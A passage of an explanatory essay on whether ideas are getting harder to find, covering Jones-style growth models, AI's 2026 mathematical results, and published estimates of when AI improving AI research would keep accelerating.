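| Crops | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Fell about 5 percent a year |
| Medicine | Years of life saved from cancer and heart disease | Fell at a similar rate |
| The US economy | Total factor productivity | Fell 41-fold since the 1930s, about 5 percent a year |

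For the whole economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 because effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed by a factor of 1.8. The medical figures are the least direct because they count scientific papers and clinical trials as effort, and a trial in 2010 could be much larger or smaller than one in 1980.

### Charles Jones's model

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. If the number triples, so does growth. But research spending by American firms has roughly tripled since 1977, while growth in sales per worker has stayed about flat. Charles Jones (1995) changed Romer's model to fit such facts. His idea production function is

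dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount added to it per year, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress. A lower λ means researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so at λ = 1/2, ten times the effort brings only 3.2 times the progress.

The exponent β (beta) determines how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. At β = 0 the formula reduces to Romer's, and a field with twice as much knowledge adds twice as much each year for the same effort. At β = 1 existing knowledge has no effect, so the same effort adds the same amount every year. When β is above 1, each addition to knowledge makes the next one smaller for the same effort.

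Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). Suppose effort grows at a rate n and technology at a steady rate g. Then R^λ grows at λn while A^(−β) shrinks at βg. The growth rate stays constant only if the two cancel, so λn = βg and

g = λn/β

Steady growth therefore requires growing effort. If effort is constant (n = 0) and β is above 0, the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises. Technology still improves, but by a shrinking percentage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula and calls this case "fizzling out".

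Estimates of β from real data vary widely, even if λ is 1 in each case. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), technology grows by 1.61 percent a year and research effort by 4.2 percent, so β is about 2.6. For chips, effort grew by about 6.7 percent a year and transistor counts by 35 percent, so β is about 0.2.

The model also implies that growth could slow in countries that rely on human researchers. Research effort can grow faster than the population for decades, as more people go to college and a larger share of them do research, but these shares can't rise forever. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones warns that American growth has been above its long-run rate for more than 50 years for such reasons and could slow markedly. If research effort grew by 1 percent a year, the American figures would imply growth of only 0.4 percent. He names AI as one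 way to avoid this slowdown, since it could supplement or even replace human researchers.

### A tenfold rise in effort

Suppose λ and β both equal 1, and technology starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent a year. Then dA/dt equals R, so research adds 0.02 a year. If research effort rises tenfold overnight and stays there, research adds 0.2 a year, and technology reaches 1 + 0.2t after t years.

Growth jumps to 20 percent at once. After ten years technology has reached 3, so the same yearly gain of 0.2 is growth of only 6.7 percent. After 45 years technology has reached 10, and growth is back at 2 percent. The last two columns of the table show what happens if effort rises tenfold and then grows by 2 percent a year.

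| Years after the jump | Technology, constant effort | Growth rate | Technology, growing effort | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 3 | 6.7% | 3.2 | 7.6% |
| 45 | 10 | 2% | 15.6 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 21 | 1% | 65 | 2.3% |

In the long run, the jump makes technology ten times better than it would otherwise have been, but the growth rate depends only on how fast effort grows. Holding growth at 20 percent would require effort to keep growing by 20 percent a year, doubling every three and a half years. By year 45, effort would have to be more than 8,000 times its level just after the jump.

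A fall in the cost of proofs resembles the jump. In the earlier example of an institute that spends 40 percent of its budget on proving, free proofs speed up research by at most 2.78 times when other work limits it moderately. With λ and β at 1, growth would rise from 2 to 5.6 percent, then fall back to 2 percent after 32 years, when technology would be at 2.78 times its starting level. The institute gets this gain only once, so any further acceleration must come from growth in the other inputs or from machines taking over more of the work.

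The results also depend heavily on the values of λ and β. With β at 2.6, as in the American data, the effect of a tenfold jump in effort wears off in about 17 years instead of 45 and leaves technology only 2.4 times better. Making technology ten times better therefore requires far more than ten times the effort.

### Easy ideas and long educations

One explanation for falling research productivity is that people find the easy ideas first. Early chemists could isolate elements with a furnace and glassware, but the newest elements are made in particle accelerators and last only moments. Chip designers had to solve harder problems each time they shrank a transistor.

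Research productivity also falls because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Benjamin Jones's *The burden of knowledge and the ‘death of the Renaissance man’* (2009) found that as knowledge grows, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams. His theory also accounts for longer doctorates. A researcher who retires at 65 and starts contributing at 30 instead of 25 loses an eighth of a career. Researchers can shorten their training by specializing, but then more of them have to work together to cover the same problem.

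*Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that new theories often make old learning unnecessary. Once astronomers accepted that planets orbit the Sun, they could find the true elliptical orbits without mastering the older system's circles upon circles. This is a good reason to doubt that the burden must always grow. But such revolutions are rare in most fields, and Benjamin Jones's data show the age at first invention rising during a period that included plenty of new theories.

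Growth in the number of researchers may also have lowered their average productivity. If the most talented people go into research first, each expansion brings in people who are less suited to it, and measured productivity falls even if ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), argue that this kind of decline is temporary because it ends when the share of people in research stops rising.

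AI helps most with the burden of knowledge. A model learns the literature once, during training, and every copy then has that knowledge without further study. It can also combine fields that no single person knows well, as when OpenAI's model applied Roman Sauer's trick to two very different problems. Adding more copies also doesn't lower their average ability. But people who want to understand the results still have to learn the background, which grows with hundreds of new manuscripts.

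AI can make hard ideas feasible to find, but it also uses up the easy ones faster, leaving harder ones for the next model. If the burden of knowledge is part of the reason β is high, replacing slow human education with model training would not only raise R once but also lower β, which would permanently raise growth. With effort growing by 4.2 percent a year, reducing β from 2.6 to 2 would raise steady growth from 1.6 to 2.1 percent a year. Nobody has measured how much of β comes from the burden of knowledge, so the size of this effect is unknown.

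### The case that ideas are not harder to find

Some economists doubt the measure itself. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an early version of the Bloom paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, can fall even when each researcher discovers as much as before. In the tenfold example, every researcher adds the same amount in year 45 as in year 1, yet measured productivity falls by 90 percent.

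Whether chip research got harder depends on whether one counts transistors or doublings. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, which multiplied it by about 3 million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues have a good reason to count doublings, since living standards are usually measured by percentage growth. The choice matters less for the American economy. Technology grows by 1.61 percent a year and research effort by 4.2 percent, so even the absolute amount that each researcher adds falls by about 2.6 percent a year.

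Fort and colleagues make a different objection, which is that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead linked patents to confidential census records from 1977 to 2021 for all American firms with employees, and studied separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

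One study found no general decline in either the number of patents firms got per research dollar or the link between patents and firm growth. Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose from 1977 to 2017. A firm that spent 10 percent more on research typically got 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end.

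After accounting for each firm's own patents, size and age, the economists found that the growth firms had in common declined after the early 1990s. One possible reason is that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas. In this study, the decline isn't explained by firms getting less out of their own. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests three causes: slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labor supply (which has lowered the rate at which people start companies), and regulation that protects incumbents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* says more simply that ideas might be "harder to sell". If any of these is the main cause, a large increase in ideas from AI would do less for growth than the Bloom figures suggest.

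Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the extra revenue American manufacturers get from an additional dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s. They also point out that if research productivity in firms had fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but they raised them. They argue that innovations become obsolete faster. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program for personal computers, led its market until Lotus released a better one in 1983. Lotus's revenue came partly from the improvement and partly from VisiCalc's lost sales, and only the improvement made the economy more productive. Firms can therefore earn high returns on research while the economy grows slowly.

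The patent evidence is limited because patents cover only some ideas, and the others could be getting scarcer, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Firms may also patent smaller advances than they used to. Fort and colleagues reply that, if so, the link between patents and growth would have weakened, and it didn't. This is a fair answer about patents' value to the firms that own them, but it doesn't address their value to everyone else, where the missing growth seems to be.

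The two sides also measure different things. Patents per dollar count new ideas per unit of effort, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per unit of effort. With β between 0 and 1, the count rises as knowledge accumulates and the growth rate per researcher falls, so both findings could be right. The findings conflict only when β is above 1, as it seems to be for the whole economy. But that estimate assumes that ideas alone drive growth, which Fort and colleagues dispute. They also complain that economists can fit almost any data by choosing a new β for each industry and period, and the gap between 0.2 for chips and 2.6 for the economy supports this complaint.

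None of this shows that constant research effort produces constant growth. American firms tripled their research spending and did not get faster growth, whatever the reason. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* offers a sensible compromise, which is that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance between the two. Over most of history, people's ability to find ideas improved faster than ideas got harder to find, so growth accelerated.

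### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics has no equivalent of crop yields, so nobody can calculate its research productivity in the same way. Counting papers would be misleading, since a minor paper counts as much as a major one. A percentage growth rate also makes little sense, because nobody knows what 2 percent more mathematical knowledge would mean.

Famous proofs have become longer, but comparing them is a biased way to judge whether new questions are getting harder. Euclid's argument about primes takes a few lines, while Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians solve easy problems quickly, so the ones that stay open for centuries are hard. The list of open problems would therefore look harder every decade even if new questions were as easy as ever.

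The burden of knowledge is easier to see. A student who wants to work on the Hodge conjecture must learn several large theories just to understand its statement, and few people can follow the latest work in more than one or two areas. A model can apply methods from all of these areas at once, so part of the sudden progress of 2026 may be results that a person with enough knowledge could have reached earlier.

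Such results would come from a backlog that can be used up. Suppose the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried had built up over the years, and mathematicians pose 400 comparable ones a year (an invented figure). A model that can solve a given share of such problems would solve that share of the backlog once, and after that only the same share of the 400 new problems each year.

| Share of problems within the model's reach | Solved in one pass through the old list | Solved in each later year |
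|---|---|---|
| 9.3%, as in October | 372 | 37 |
| 45% | 1,800 | 180 |
| All | 4,000 | 400 |

The number of solutions falls by 90 percent after the first pass, however good the model is, because the old list holds ten years' worth of questions. Successive better models can hide this drop for some time. Raising the share of questions a model can solve from 9.3 percent to 45 percent would produce another 1,428 solutions from the old list, which would look like a lasting increase in the rate of solutions to anyone who counted only results.

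The most famous results of 2026 seem to have used up part of a fixed supply of problems. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and on the Navier–Stokes problem for roughly 90 years, and neither can be solved again. But solved problems also lead to new ones, as the Unique Games proof did on the first evening Dana Moshkovitz spent with it. If each solution suggests more than one good question, new questions will appear as fast as models solve old ones.

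A few months of results aren't enough to settle this. In the tenfold example, growth is still 16.7 percent after one year, which would be hard to distinguish from a permanent rise to 20 percent. A better test would be to keep one model fixed and give it only problems that mathematicians pose after its release. Its success rate on those problems, multiplied by the number of good new problems each year, would estimate the lasting flow.

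## When AI that improves AI would keep accelerating

A better AI model can help build its successor, whereas a new theorem can't prove the next one by itself. In a 1965 essay that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". That conclusion doesn't follow if ideas get harder to find, because the better machine also faces a harder design problem. Each improvement may then take longer than the last, even when machines do all the work.

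In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed number of computers and no human staff. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. How quickly efficiency doubles again depends on how many papers that takes.

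| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and speeds up if it takes only one and a half times as many. The pace would stay constant only if each doubling took exactly twice as many papers, because the workforce also doubles each time. If the faster pattern continued, the laboratory would get through infinitely many doublings in eight months, so a physical limit would have to stop it at some point. Machines do all the research in every case, so full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration.

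### Three numbers to multiply

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep getting faster without growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, it could begin while people still do much of the research, because it depends only on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one.

They start from Charles Jones's formula, in which technology grows at the rate R^λ × A^(−β). R is research effort, and A is now algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If A rises by 1 percent, ideas get harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. But better algorithms also make AI more capable, which adds to research effort. If R rises by x percent as a result, the growth rate rises by λx percent. Progress accelerates if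 λx is greater than β, or equivalently if (λ/β) × x is greater than 1.

The number x combines two elasticities: how much capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and how much research effort responds to capability. The condition is therefore

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when growth is steady. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Ideally, they would measure research effort by weighting the growth of each input (staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers) by its share of spending, but AI companies don't publish these shares. The weights for staff and chips hardly matter, though, because both have roughly tripled each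 year. Research effort has therefore grown about as fast as algorithmic efficiency, so the return to research is about 1.

The estimate of how strongly capability responds to efficiency comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Scores rise by about 6.5 points when training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or by about 7 points when it triples. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an efficiency gain from better algorithms raises the score as much as an equal proportional increase in computation. They define capability so that its logarithm rises by 1 with each ECI point, which makes the response 6.5.

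Almost no data exist on the remaining number, which is how strongly research effort responds to capability. For progress to keep accelerating, it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would just reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

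To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

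To see what 0.56 means, suppose algorithmic efficiency triples. The ECI score rises by about 7 points, which multiplies research effort by about 1.9. But with a return to research of 1, effort would have to triple to keep progress at the same pace. Progress would slow unless companies made up the difference by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Company budgets provide a second way to estimate the missing number. Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. In their model, the effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. Increasing total effort by 15 percent would therefore require that share to be at least half, and slightly more than all research spending at the low end of the 15 to 30 percent range. However,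 the estimates of a point's worth date from 2023 and may be too low for current models.

### How easily the answer changes

Small changes to these estimates can push the product above 1. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. The threefold figure covers only the first and largest stage. Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold estimate but don't calculate its implications. If nothing else changes, it raises the return to research to ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15 to about 7 percent per point, below the estimated 9 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other productivity gains.

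| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Product if efficiency triples each year | Product if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 times | 0.84 | 1.77 |

With a fourfold gain, the product reaches 1 when algorithmic efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Staff were judging their own productivity, and making them faster doesn't make experiments faster. With a twofold gain, the product stays below 1 even if efficiency grows tenfold a year.

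Faster progress may also have come from more effort, in which case the return to research is lower than 2.1. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI accounts for a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold over a year while the other inputs tripled, research effort would have grown about 4.3-fold. Even if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold, the return to research would then be 1.6 and the product 0.9.

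The estimate of 9 percent per point is also an average since early 2025, and recent models may contribute more per point than earlier ones. If the first 8 of the 16 points brought no gain and the last 8 brought all of it, each recent point would have raised productivity by 17 percent. The product would then be 1.13 even if efficiency only triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

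The 6.5 figure is better measured, but it comes from a period when companies kept training larger models. Some algorithms help a lot in large training runs and very little in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, further improvements of this kind might do little for capability, and the 6.5 would shrink. But companies may have found such algorithms because they expected ever larger training runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at the current scale.

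### Acceleration in proofs and code only

To keep the feedback loop going, AI only has to get better at work that improves AI. Much of this work is writing programs and making them faster, and a computer can score each attempt within minutes or hours. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate along with AI's ability to write code and proofs, even while its ability to run a clinical trial or manage a company improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad.

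Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles at the pace of the accelerating laboratory, first in 2 months, then in 1.5, then in 1.1. Each doubling adds 4 points to the AI's score on tests of mathematics and code. On tests of broader work, the first doubling adds 4 points, the second 2 and the third 1. The mathematics and code score then rises faster with each doubling, by 2.0, 2.7 and 3.6 points a month, while the broader score rises more slowly, by 2.0, 1.3 and 0.9.

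The broader gains could shrink like this if they depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, such as drug trial results. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They expect it could solve old problems in mathematics and help chemists design new materials by computer, while messier subjects lag behind. They also say it might spread if an AI system optimizing only its own scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

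The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with narrow acceleration, but they aren't evidence of a self-sustaining loop. AI companies also used far more chips and staff that year, and a rapid increase in those inputs can produce the same results without such a loop.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, and this could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing, 50 for each of two necessary components, and AI can improve only the second. The run will still need at least 50 units, however much AI improves that component.

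| Efficiency of the second component | Computing for the whole run | Overall efficiency | Second component's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 times | 66.7 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 50 | 2 | 0% |

This is Amdahl's law again, and here it also weakens the feedback loop. The last column shows the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second component. It falls from 0.5 to 0.09 when that component becomes ten times as efficient.

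The product in the acceleration condition has to be multiplied by this share. If the product would be 4 with AI improving both components equally, the result is 4 × 0.5 = 2 at first, and progress on the second component accelerates. When that component has become three times as efficient, the result is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and its acceleration stops, and only improvements to the first component could restart it.

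A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. If the programs that do a chip's arithmetic already use half of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. AI will probably help most where researchers can check an improvement quickly, such as in making a finished model cheaper to run. It will probably help less with choosing a new model design, because a real test requires a large training run. So several months of measured acceleration would be weak evidence that it will last, unless the slow parts of the work were speeding up too.

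### If AI does all the research

Other models reach more dramatic conclusions, mostly because they describe what would happen after AI takes over AI research completely. Eth and Davidson use a single number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. In Jones's notation it is λ/β, the return to research. If AI does all the research and doubling software quality doubles research effort, the other two terms of Cunningham and colleagues' condition multiply to 1, so acceleration requires only that r be greater than 1.

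Eth and Davidson draw on estimates of r for several kinds of software, with central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They argue that these numbers leave out two sources of progress. Improvements made after the main training run could double r, and so could new abilities, as opposed to doing the same tasks more efficiently. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4. The upper part of this range depends on the two adjustments, which are much less certain than the original estimates.

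They also show that progress could be very fast without accelerating. Suppose automation brings the doubling time of software down to one month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better in the first year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument with newer estimates. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but also Eth and Davidson, so it isn't an independent confirmation. It cites studies with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging these studies gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. After full automation, each doubling of software quality would take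 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, as a doubling does today, nine doublings would take about 17 months. AI would then be improving ten times as fast as now.

The 17-month estimate depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers increases progress by a factor of 2.6, although duplicated work should keep λ below 1. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. The estimates of r are also imprecise, and in two of the three areas the 90 percent interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Because computing power was growing quickly when the data were collected, some of the progress that the studies attribute to researchers may have come from better computers.

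Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues and agree that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. The two papers differ because Cunningham and colleagues measure how AI contributes to research now, while Chan and colleagues assume that it does all the research. Putting an r of 1.4 into Cunningham and colleagues' calculation raises the result only from 0.56 to 0.78. The result passes 1 if the product of the other two terms also rises from 0.56 to 1, as Chan and colleagues assume it would under full automation. That assumption is optimistic if research also needs experiments that take a fixed amount of computing, because doubling the number of AI researchers would then less than double research effort.

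### When AI also pays for more computers

All of these calculations hold the supply of computers fixed, but better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop, along with feedback between fields of research such as software and hardware. In its simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is physically impossible, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

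Their conclusion is compatible with a product of 0.56 today because they assume full automation of software research and let the supply of computers grow. Cunningham and colleagues also extend their condition to include money, in which case the economic loops would have to add the missing 0.44. If extra income paid only for larger training runs, each ECI point would have to raise income by about 7 percent (0.44/6.5).

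The whole economy is nowhere near that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8 percent over three years. A single AI company could come much closer, because its revenue can grow quickly while the rest of the economy hardly changes. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But this loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because a new data center takes years to build, while a company can use a better model for research the day it is ready.

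### Two thresholds instead of one

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticizes the idea that research effort is a single quantity. If it were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a billion copies of a mediocre AI system may never have the idea that a better one would have. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing.

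Improvements in efficiency and in capability each have their own return, and acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Improving only capability lets AI do more and more tasks, but they all have to share a fixed supply of chips.

The return to efficiency is simpler to estimate. Tadepalli combines four studies and finds that the computing needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the number of researchers grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two factors' logarithms is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold.

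Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take people an hour has a time horizon of one hour. Since 2023 the longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software, so with a fixed supply of chips a doubling would take about nine months. The distribution of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still required people. If people have to do half of the work now, they would have to do only a fifth nine months later.

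This raises the limit on research much more than it seems to. In Benjamin Jones's model with θ = −1, unlimited machine work speeds up research by a factor of at most 1 divided by the square of the share of work that people still do. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can replace each other slightly more easily, which raises the exponent from 2 to about 2.6. With that exponent, the maximum speedup rises from 6 to about 60 when the human share falls from a half to a fifth. The return to capability is 3.45, far above the threshold.

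Tadepalli then repeats the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the draws, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, and it treats an AI system with better research judgment than any person as merely more efficient.

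The return of 1.07 is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' product of 0.56. Their product describes how research responds to better AI now, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's condition describes where the trends lead if AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. People would eventually do almost none of the work, and research effort would grow as fast as AI's efficiency, which is nearly what Chan and colleagues assume from the start. The product could stay below 1 if the trend in time horizons stopped because the last tasks were unlike those in METR's tests.

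Even if both thresholds are met, the acceleration might be slow. With a return of 1.07 and a λ of 1, making AI a thousand times more efficient would eventually make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, progress would be about 15 times as fast. The largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results is how fast efficiency is currently growing. The four studies' estimates range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold. The return to efficiency is 0.1 at the lowest of these estimates and 1.4 at the highest.

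## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

Machine-generated proofs have done little to speed up AI research so far. They can establish that a new algorithm needs fewer steps than an existing one, but the new algorithms so far save noticeable time only on inputs far larger than any computer could hold. Most questions in AI research are about how a model will behave after training, and researchers answer them by training one. AI has sped up this work, mainly by writing code and running experiments. Estimates of the speedup range from nothing significant at Google DeepMind to a doubling at Anthropic.

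### What the new algorithms are worth

The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered it to 1.9992, building on a proof by an unreleased Anthropic model. They also lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network.

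On a list of n numbers, the new 3SUM method reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008, which is 1.7 percent for a billion numbers. It would halve the number of steps only on a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For shortest routes in a network of a million points, the saving is 0.7 percent. Even these savings probably wouldn't appear in practice, because methods of this kind tend to need extra work at each step. A new bound for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is an equally slight improvement.

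The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters more in theory but is no more useful in practice. Older algorithms for 3-SAT take about 1.31ⁿ steps. If the constant in OpenAI's exponent were 1, the new algorithm would beat them only on problems with more than 10^75 variables.

AI training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, so these problems take up little of its computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention a more useful discovery. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for faster programs, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 percent, which would save $10 million on a $1 billion training run. This didn't require a proof, because running a program shows whether it is faster.

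Most of the work of improving a model has even less to do with mathematics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on AI use inside the company, describes the usual steps. Researchers think of an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and add the ideas that work to the main training run. No theorem predicts whether new training data will make a model better at chemistry. In automated AI research, getting reliable evidence about an idea takes the most resources, and proposing one takes few by comparison, according to *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026).

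### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

If AI supplied unlimited research labor, progress would depend on whether extra thinking could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated this from the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing power. If σ is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits progress.

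They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing, so the mix shows how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of computing, and a company then uses about 20 percent more computing per employee, σ is about 2. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and computing prices from chip rental rates. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes.

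They then repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest training runs, instead of raw computing. This time σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

An invented company shows how the same facts can give two opposite answers.

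| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Price of a unit of computing | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Units needed for a near-frontier experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Experiments | 10 | 20 |
| Computing units per researcher | 0.1 | 1 |

Wages have quadrupled relative to the price of computing, and the company uses ten times as much computing per researcher. That gives σ = ln 10/ln 4, or about 1.7, so the two inputs look like substitutes. But the company has always run one experiment for every ten researchers, even though the cost of an experiment has risen from $1 million to $5 million, making it 2.5 times as expensive relative to a researcher. Measured this way, σ is zero. The company bought more computing because its experiments grew, and it never replaced any researchers.

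The second estimate would be a strong argument for a chip bottleneck if the data were better. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. They also point out that controlling for the size of training runs changes σ, which shouldn't happen if raw computing is the right measure. But research computing in their data is a fixed fraction of training computing, so the control would probably have changed σ even if raw computing were the right measure.

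The first estimate isn't secure either. Calculating computing costs another way lowered σ to 0.89. The paper describes this result as similar to the main one, but it is below the threshold rather than above it.

### Getting more from each experiment

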